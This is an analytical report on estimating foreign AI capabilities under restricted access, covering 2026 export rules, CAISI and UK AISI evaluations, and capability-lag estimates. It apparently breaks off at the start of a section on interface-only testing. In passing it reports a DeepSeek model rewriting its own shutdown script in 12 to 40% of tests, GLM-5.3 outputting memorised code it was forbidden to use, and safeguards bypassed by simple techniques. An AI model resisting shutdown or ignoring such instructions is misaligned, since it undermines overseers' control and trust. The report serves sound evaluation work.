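# Judging another country's AI capabilities when its models can be reached only through restricted channels

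## What outsiders can reach and what stays hidden

Many governments and research institutes want to know how capable another country's AI is, but they cannot inspect foreign laboratories at will. They rely on what developers and authorities there release: models that anyone can download, paid access to models over the internet, published test scores, staged demonstrations, and in some cases nothing. Most documented estimates are of Chinese models, but officials in Beijing or Delhi face the same obstacle when they judge American ones. The obstacle grew on both sides in 2026.

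Assessors are usually asked how capable another country's AI systems are and how sure they are. The answer depends on whether the question is about capability, release or use. Capability is what a model can do when a competent team gets the best out of it. Release is what the developer has made available to others, and use is who runs the model and how much. The three can differ widely. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, a Bloomberg report of November 2026. This describes use rather than capability, since a cheap model can spread widely without being the strongest. Ding and Anderson reported the same month, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Tencent, another Chinese developer, cut offensive cyber functions out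 of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Tests of Hy4 therefore measure the release, which is less capable in offensive cyber operations than the model Tencent could have shipped.

### The terms of measurement

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers learned from data. Developers call these numbers weights, or parameters when they count them. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without going through the developer. A developer that keeps the file to itself can still sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers, which send back the model's answer but not the weights.

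Testers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are easy to inflate, by accident or on purpose. If a model's training texts included the tasks or their answers, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem called contamination. The usual defence is a held-out benchmark, whose owner keeps the tasks secret.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16, 2026, it reported a score of 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, against 75.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), a post on the technical blog TecAdmin, reports that Alibaba ran these tests itself at the model's highest reasoning setting, one step above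 the default, and that nobody had independently checked them. A customer who tries Qwen4-Max with default settings is testing it under somewhat different conditions, and a half-point gap is too small to support a claim about which country leads.

Capability lag expresses the gap between such scores as time. If an American model reaches a certain score in January and the first Chinese model to match it comes out in September, the lag on that benchmark is eight months. The lag between the same two countries may differ on another benchmark. Because the calculation uses release dates, it excludes models that developers in either country have finished but not released.

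### The ladder of access

How much outsiders can establish about a model depends mainly on how they can access it. The table orders the types of access from most open to most closed.

| Level of access | What outsiders can test | What they take on trust | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Behaviour with any prompt, tool or computing budget; internal workings; response to further training; size | The developer's account of how it trained the model | Training data and code; stronger versions the developer kept |
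| Hosted model (app, website or API) | Answers to the requests that the service permits | That the servers run the model named, unaltered; its size | Weights; the exact effect of filters |
| Domestic users or approved partners only | Nothing directly | Reports by the developer and its partners | Whatever the partners may not disclose |
| Unreleased model | Nothing | Announcements, leaks, remarks by staff | Usually its scores, sometimes its existence |
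| Secret state system | Nothing | Official statements, if any | Usually its existence |

Open weights are the best material an assessor can get, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used them to test Chinese models. But ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that developers of open-weight models keep their training data, preprocessing and training code private. An outsider can therefore measure what the finished model does but will struggle to say how efficiently its developers built it, which matters for guessing what they will build next.

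Anyone testing a hosted model is also testing the filters that the provider has put around it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model in late November 2026. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with the filters on. A foreign tester limited to the filtered service would have recorded about 12% and had no way to find the higher figure. Testers also have to trust the provider about facts they could otherwise check. Alibaba states that Qwen4-Max, which it offers only through its servers, has 2.4 trillion parameters, but outsiders would need the weights to confirm this. TecAdmin noted at the launch that Alibaba had published no technical report on the model. In conversations of several turns, the service also returns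 part of the model's reasoning as an encrypted block. These limits, and the risk that a provider quietly serves a different model, affect all testing done through an interface.

When a developer restricts a model to approved partners, outsiders know the model exists and can read what the developer says about it, but they depend on tests run by others. For unreleased models, they have even less information and have to reason from indirect evidence such as chips, hiring and past release patterns. They can never fully rule out a strong model that no outsider has seen.

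The public record contains almost nothing about secret state systems. The export rules Beijing proposed in October 2026 offer one hint of how it thinks about them. According to a law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026), the rules would ban the export of high-performance AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for use in defence, critical infrastructure and core government systems. This shows that regulators consider such systems worth guarding, but not how good the systems are.

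### American limits in 2026

The United States narrowed access first, mainly because of cyber capability. Ding and Anderson describe how Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work.

In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and the general-purpose Fable. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the export controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards. When Reuters reported these events on July 8, Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

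Fable, a hosted model, became unreachable and then available again within weeks, and anyone halfway through evaluating it in June lost access. Foreign assessors can avoid this risk when a model's weights are available to download, because no later order can recall their copy.

OpenAI restricted what its model would do as well as who could use it. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. An outsider with an ordinary subscription can therefore measure Astra's mathematics or coding but learn very little about how useful it would be in a cyberattack, because a low cyber score would reflect the refusals.

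Chinese officials were already having to judge Mythos without being able to run it. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that it could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might deploy it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, publicly argued that China needed its own Mythos.

### China's July talks and October draft

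That worry was part of the background when China's Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other firms in the early summer. According to The Straits Times, three people familiar with the meetings said officials discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the limits could apply to both closed and more open models, and might cover only future ones. Nothing was settled, and the ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts had outlined one possible system, in which basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would not be released publicly or would be kept inside China.

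The proposal that followed on October 16 was narrower. In Announcement 48 of 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. For large models, the draft mainly covers technology transfer and does not affect most foreign use of online services.

A developer would need a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of three conditions. As ChinaTalk explains, core technology means the weights and also key checkpoints (saved intermediate states of the model), source code, architecture design and methods for faster training and operation. The conditions are:

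- training compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a "global leading" level, which a note to the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

No Chinese model meets the compute condition yet. The research group Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. However, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models that met the size condition as of October, each with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. It expected the next releases from several other developers to meet it too.

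The two measures give different results because many Chinese developers, short of computing power, build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks on any given piece of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active at a time and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Qwen4-Max activates 71 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters. By that rule, it would have to train on about 235 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, but its total size already puts it over the parameter threshold. It is unclear whether regulators will count total or active parameters, a question the Chinese law firm Han Kun raised in an analysis cited by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper carrying a Reuters report.

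The top-ten condition is the vaguest and, for foreign assessors, the most awkward. It refers to rankings by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, on overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency, worldwide call volume "or others", but does not name the rankings that count. Call volume measures use, so a popular but middling model could qualify as "leading", as ChinaTalk notes. If foreign rankings can place a model under control, a Chinese developer that wants to export freely has a reason to avoid ranking high in them, and an outside test then changes the behaviour it is meant to record, though nobody has shown a developer doing this.

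Separate entries concern training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's analysis of the catalogue revision, says that models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services would be banned, and models trained on "important data" would need a licence, with exceptions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Bloomberg's first report, combined the important-data entry and the parameter threshold as if a model had to meet both. The law firm treats them as independent, and ChinaTalk and Reuters also give the size threshold without any condition about data.

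The commerce ministry set out the exemption for services in answers to journalists, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reproduced in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Foreign customers may keep using restricted models through APIs, apps, websites and online software, and through light versions that run on their own devices. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a developer that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The ministry worded the exemption for restricted models and gave no such assurance for models under an outright ban, so a system trained on core data might be entirely unavailable to foreign users.

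Open release gets easier treatment too. The ministry promised automatic licences for making AI technology open source, a process it described as amounting to "report and export", and it excluded anything already public through open release or academic papers from the controls. Foreigners can therefore keep testing weights they have already downloaded, and the rules would apply to later generations of models.

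One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately, on October 16. It requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let it come under foreign control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights as an example, and warns companies that the promised exemptions and automatic licences are not binding until the final catalogue and its procedures are published.

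Comments closed on November 15, and by early December there was no sign that China had adopted the final catalogue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law-firm note dated December 3, still describes a proposal, but it refers to the consultation in the present tense, so the firm may have written it some weeks earlier. In the autumn, a source told Reuters that China expected to adopt the rules by the end of the year and issue guidance on applying them later, according to The Standard. Until China adopts them, only the registration duty is in force, and Akin considered even its scope unsettled on November 20.

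### What the rules change for foreign testers

Rules that permit access to models but restrict the transfer of weights push foreign testers to query hosted models instead of downloading them. Commercial incentives also favor hosted access. The consultant Alfredo Montufar-Helu told Reuters that the market was "already" heading toward "the structure the leadership prefers", with research kept in China and access sold abroad. This arrangement can suit a business, since its customers mostly want answers from the model. But an assessor can no longer switch off filters, retrain the model or repeat a test on an identical copy a year later.

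Qwen4-Max is an early case. Alibaba launched it the day after the comment period on the draft rules ended. Stan (2026) observed in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba promised smaller open-weight models from the same series, which foreign testers will be able to examine thoroughly to establish a minimum for what the flagship can do. The timing alone does not show that the draft rules led Alibaba to keep the weights closed. The company may have wanted to protect its revenue, and it had also tightened security after a run of incidents that raised fears about open models and hacking.

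Open weights may also become a less reliable guide to the models used in China. A person briefed on the discussions told Reuters that, in a worst case, developers might have to maintain separate domestic and overseas versions of the same downloadable model. A foreign laboratory could then examine the overseas version thoroughly and still be wrong about the one Chinese users run. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have already taken a step in that direction by reducing the cyber functions in their latest models, although they did so for safety reasons that many Western researchers would endorse.

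Other observers expect much less to change. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that the draft shows Beijing can stop the outflow of open models but is not doing so now. The first cases fit her view. On October 22, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing (relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). If automatic licences work as the ministry describes, developers could keep releasing large open models with little more than a filing.

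This evidence is favourable but thin. It comes from a state outlet with an interest in calming foreign customers, and it concerns registration, a lighter procedure than the licensing that would replace it. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to release large models before the rules become final, because the draft exempts technology that is already public. A burst of open releases late in 2026 would therefore be equally consistent with a lasting commitment to openness and a rush to beat the deadline.

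The state's licence is also no longer the only approval required. On December 3 DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires separate internal approvals for hosted service and open-weight release, so foreigners may never be able to download a model they can query. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that the company will compare each candidate's abilities with those of the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones, and will scrutinise the most capable systems most closely before any open release. Foreign assessors would most want to examine the weights of those systems.

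## Testing a model that can be downloaded

Open weights let a foreign tester choose the hardware, settings and tools. For example, CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and reported on it at the start of May.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran the model itself, on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, including those for how much text the model takes in at once, how random its answers are and how long it may reason. Errors at this stage are easy to make and hard to notice, because a model whose answers are cut off too early or whose weights are loaded incorrectly still writes fluent text but scores lower. To check for such errors, CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had published. This made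 a serious configuration error unlikely.

CAISI also committed in advance to a list of nine benchmarks in five domains, so it could not drop a test because the result was unwelcome. Two of the benchmarks were held-out. One was the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles that their owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, does not publish but may have shown to a few outside parties. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps to itself. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version behaves like the old one.

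Tasks like PortBench need an agent, a program that lets the model run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. A better agent can raise a model's score, so CAISI gave every model the same simple one, which comes with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It also capped how much text each model could use per task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

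weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent rereads the history of its work at every step, so its total input soon becomes much larger than the other token counts, and the formula counts it at only 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million different ones, or 10 million counting rereading. Its weighted total is 630,000 tokens, made up of 200,000 for writing, 230,000 for the different tokens it read, and 200,000 for total input. That is within the limit of 1 million that CAISI set for PortBench and its cyber tasks, but over the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a public test that uses real bug reports from software projects.

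The table shows the share of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
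| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead in science and mathematics. It trails by 14 to 17 percentage points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive.

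CAISI's earlier evaluations found similarly uneven performance. In September 2025 CAISI compared three older DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing developer Moonshot, which it considered the most capable Chinese model when it was released. Kimi scored 93.1% on the SMT mathematics problems, against 91.8% for GPT-5, but only 40.0% on the hacking challenges in Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5.

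### From many tasks to one score

A plain average of such percentages is hard to interpret, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which AI models take the place of students and benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, both unknown at the start. The probability p that the model solves the task is

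p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. As ability rises above difficulty, its probability of success approaches 1. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

The formula is easiest to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale similar to chess ratings, on which a lead of d points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400). A 200-point lead roughly triples the odds, and a 400-point lead multiplies them by ten.

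V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds on any given task are 10^(199/400), or about 3.1 times as high. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, which makes its odds about 14 times as high. What this means in practice depends on the task:

| If V4 Pro solves a task | Opus 4.6 should solve it | GPT-5.5 should solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 26% of the time | 61% of the time |
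| 50% of the time | 76% of the time | 93% of the time |
| 90% of the time | 97% of the time | 99% of the time |

The three models are hard to tell apart on easy tasks. This is one reason the mathematics benchmarks, on which all three score above 90%, are a poor measure of the gap between their capabilities.

The method describes a model's ability with a single number, which suits V4 Pro badly because it beats Opus 4.6 at mathematics but is well behind it on abstract puzzles. Its overall score therefore depends on how much each domain counts. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain. Under this rule, among the nine benchmarks in the first table, ARC-AGI-2 alone counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro trails most, carry half the total weight. These weights are defensible,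 but someone mainly interested in scientific question-answering would choose others and rate V4 Pro higher. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, does not account for the choice of weights.

### From a score to a lag

CAISI expresses the score as a lag by plotting the scores of each country's most capable released models against their release dates. V4 Pro performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a trend line through each country's successive top models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

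If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the best American score rose by 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. At that pace, the 28-point margin equals about half a month of progress. But progress was not steady. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, and by April GPT-5.5 had scored 261 points higher. An eight-month lag measures how long ago American developers reached V4 Pro's level, not how far they have advanced since.

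DeepSeek's own results implied a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The two estimates can differ by six months even if every reported score is accurate, because DeepSeek's report did not include ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, PortBench or CTF-Archive. A developer that reports mainly the tests its model does well on will make the model look less far behind than it is.

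Contamination may also have contributed, but CAISI's comparison cannot separate the two causes. A model would do worse on the secret tests than on the public ones if it had memorised the public answers, or if it were weaker at the kind of work the secret tests involve.

Memorisation can matter even when the tasks are new. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests of a later Chinese model by the security company Irregular, which planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. The model may have spotted Irregular's changes because it remembered the original code. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorised code even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden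 this. A secret task built on public code is therefore only partly held-out, and cutting off internet access does not solve the problem. Irregular had seen the same reliance on memory in closed models, so the weakness is not specifically Chinese.

### GLM-5.2: different lags for different abilities

CAISI's next full assessment was of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, and it warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. It used a compressed version that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. To check that compression had not made the model much worse, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics competition. It also found that scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5 to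 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which only tells the model how to lay out its answer.

For comparison, CAISI had versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the restricted Claude Mythos Preview without the developers' outer filters, which block many cyber requests. A Chinese institute attempting the same comparison would at best have the filtered public versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so it would underestimate the American models, at least in cyber.

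CAISI fitted separate scoring models for overall ability and for cyber, and got different lags. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind. In cyber, it was comparable to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

A four-month lag in cyber did not mean that GLM-5.2 was close to the best American models. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, GPT-5.5 reached 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. American cyber ability had jumped between February and June, and GLM-5.2 matched the level from before the jump. (CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on this test, with 32%.)

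CAISI's figures are weak evidence that Chinese developers caught up by two months between V4 Pro in the spring and GLM-5.2 in June. On each of the seven mathematics, science and software benchmarks that CAISI reports for both models, their scores differ by about two percentage points at most. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was released about four months after GPT-5. GLM-5.2's better cyber results may explain part of the different matches. CAISI also changed its tests between May and July, dropping ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks, and adding ExploitBench, so at least some of the apparent catching up could come from the new mix of tests.

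### Other estimates of the lag

UK AISI tested the same two Chinese models on its own private cyber tasks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier, including Opus 4.6. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

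The institute also ran the models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One of these, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a stalled run does not show whether the model lacked hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan.

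Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and compares open models with closed ones, whichever country they come from. It put open models' average lag at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months. The lag is longer on its more specialised measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, reports that GLM-5.3 matched the level that the best closed models had reached in cyber six to seven months earlier.

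*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another independent estimate, using the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. For each leading open model, it measures how long before the model's release a closed model first reached the same score. In June, GLM-5.2 had 51 points, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 60.

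| Estimate | Models compared | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Oct. 2025 | Leading open and closed models | ECI | 3 months on average |
| DeepSeek's results as read by CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with GPT-5 | Five domains, some tests held-out | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open and closed models since January | ECI | 4 months on average |
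| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6; V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 | Short cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
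| Epoch AI, Sept. 2026 | Leading open and closed models | Furniture-assembly photos | About 7 months |
| Barry, Oct. 2026 | GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |

Most of these figures can be true at once. Tests of GLM-5.2 within a few weeks of its release put it 3.4, four, six and almost seven months behind the frontier. Since the model was the same and the dates were close, the spread comes from the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 was closest to the frontier on a broad index and on short cyber tasks, and furthest behind on long simulated attacks. That fits CAISI's finding that Chinese models do better at answering questions than at extended work with tools.

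The groups being compared also differ. CAISI compares China with the United States, while Epoch and UK AISI compare open models with closed ones. The leading open models in 2026 were mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons often involve the same models, but their results could diverge quickly. A strong American open model would shorten the lag Epoch measures without changing the one CAISI measures, and a Chinese flagship available only as a hosted model, like Qwen4-Max, could do the reverse.

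The lag is shortest on the day a model comes out, and it grows until the next release if rivals keep improving. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. A lag estimated just before one of its launches could therefore be several months longer than one estimated just after.

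CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, while Epoch's figures show open models further behind in cyber than overall. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch's cyber figure is for GLM-5.3, a later model, and its overall average dates from May. In between, open developers had to catch up with the jump in cyber ability that closed models had made in April. UK AISI had warned that its estimate of four to seven months could not be used to predict whether they would succeed.

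*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by late November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. This 18-point gap can't be compared with the nine-point gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime. The article also cites Mozilla's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag. Its headline figure of "up to nine months" is a forecast of the lag that American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) might cause, and nobody has measured a lag of that size.

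All of these estimates put Chinese or open models behind, and Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown a Chinese lag over the past year. For released models in 2026, independent estimates of the lag range from about three to eight months. Anyone who needs a narrower figure has to say which ability it is for.

### Objections to CAISI's method

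CAISI's figures attract more suspicion than most, partly because outsiders cannot check some of its tests. Nobody else can run PortBench. CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description later, and the July assessment describes the test in only two sentences. If its choice of programming languages happened to suit American models, readers could not tell. Outsiders also cannot recompute V4 Pro's 800 points, because the scoring method uses results on individual tasks and the published tables give only an average for each benchmark.

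Secrecy protects the tests from contamination, and outsiders can still partly check the results. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, controls the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Most of the other benchmarks are public, and anyone with enough chips can download V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 and repeat those tests. UK AISI came close to independently replicating CAISI's cyber result. It used its own private tasks and, on the short ones, matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, the same American model that CAISI had matched it with. No comparable check exists for the overall estimate of an eight-month lag, which depends heavily on the two held-out benchmarks.

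CAISI is also an office of the US Department of Commerce, evaluating its own country's main rival. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the department's head, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI also describes itself as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, so it has a working relationship with the companies whose models score higher.

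The published findings are less one-sided than that announcement. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American model, but seven months later it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. An agency trying to flatter American companies would have had reason to leave out the last two findings. Committing to the benchmarks in advance prevents an evaluator from picking them after seeing the scores, but the evaluator can still choose benchmarks it expects to favour one side.

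Open weights offer a further protection, because many groups with different interests can test the same file. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it claimed a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for the restricted Mythos 5, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Nobody had verified these figures at the time, but within three months CAISI, Epoch, Irregular and Anthropic had all tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous, while Z.ai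 has an interest in making it look strong. But both companies, along with CAISI and Irregular, consider it unusually capable in cyber for an open model, and anyone who doubts this can run the weights and test it.

The hardest objection to answer is that CAISI runs every model with the same agent, when a model may do better with tools its developer designed for it. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and budgets. CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, but GPQA is a question-and-answer test, so the match shows that CAISI loaded and ran the model correctly, not that the agent brought out its best work on long tasks. AISI says its own setup probably underestimates open models slightly, since it did no special work to improve their performance. The American models may also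 do better with other tools, so it is unclear how much the gap would change.

Runs with the same token budget can also differ widely in cost. UK AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Extra attempts help little if the model always stalls at the same step, but they do help on tasks it solves occasionally. A comparison at equal cost might therefore give V4 Pro a shorter lag in cyber than the published one.

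### What the developer has not released

Even a perfect test of downloaded weights measures only the model the developer chose to publish. The result is a lower bound on the developer's capabilities, which may be much higher. For example, The Business Times reported that as of late November, Z.ai had released GLM-5.4 but not the larger GLM-5.5.

The minimum can also rise without a new base model, which is the product of the large and expensive first stage of training. Z.ai said it made GLM-5.3 by further training the same base it used for GLM-5.2, in longer and more varied task environments. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in early July, so it measured that base with only the training Z.ai had done by June. Six weeks later, Z.ai announced a version with much stronger cyber abilities. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further, but CAISI did not try this. It also left the models' trained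 refusals in place, so its scores do not show the most that a determined user could get out of GLM-5.2.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones mostly compare release dates, but developers in either country may hold a finished model back for weeks or months to test it, strengthen its safeguards or keep it from competitors. A six-month lag between releases therefore understates the lag between laboratories if Chinese developers release their models sooner after training than American developers do, and overstates it if they wait longer.

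## Testing a model through an interface only

CAISI had its own copy of GLM-5.2, so it could reload the model, change the settings and repeat a test. Someone testing a hosted model such as Qwen4-Max sees only the questions they send and the answers they get back.

### From the account to the answer

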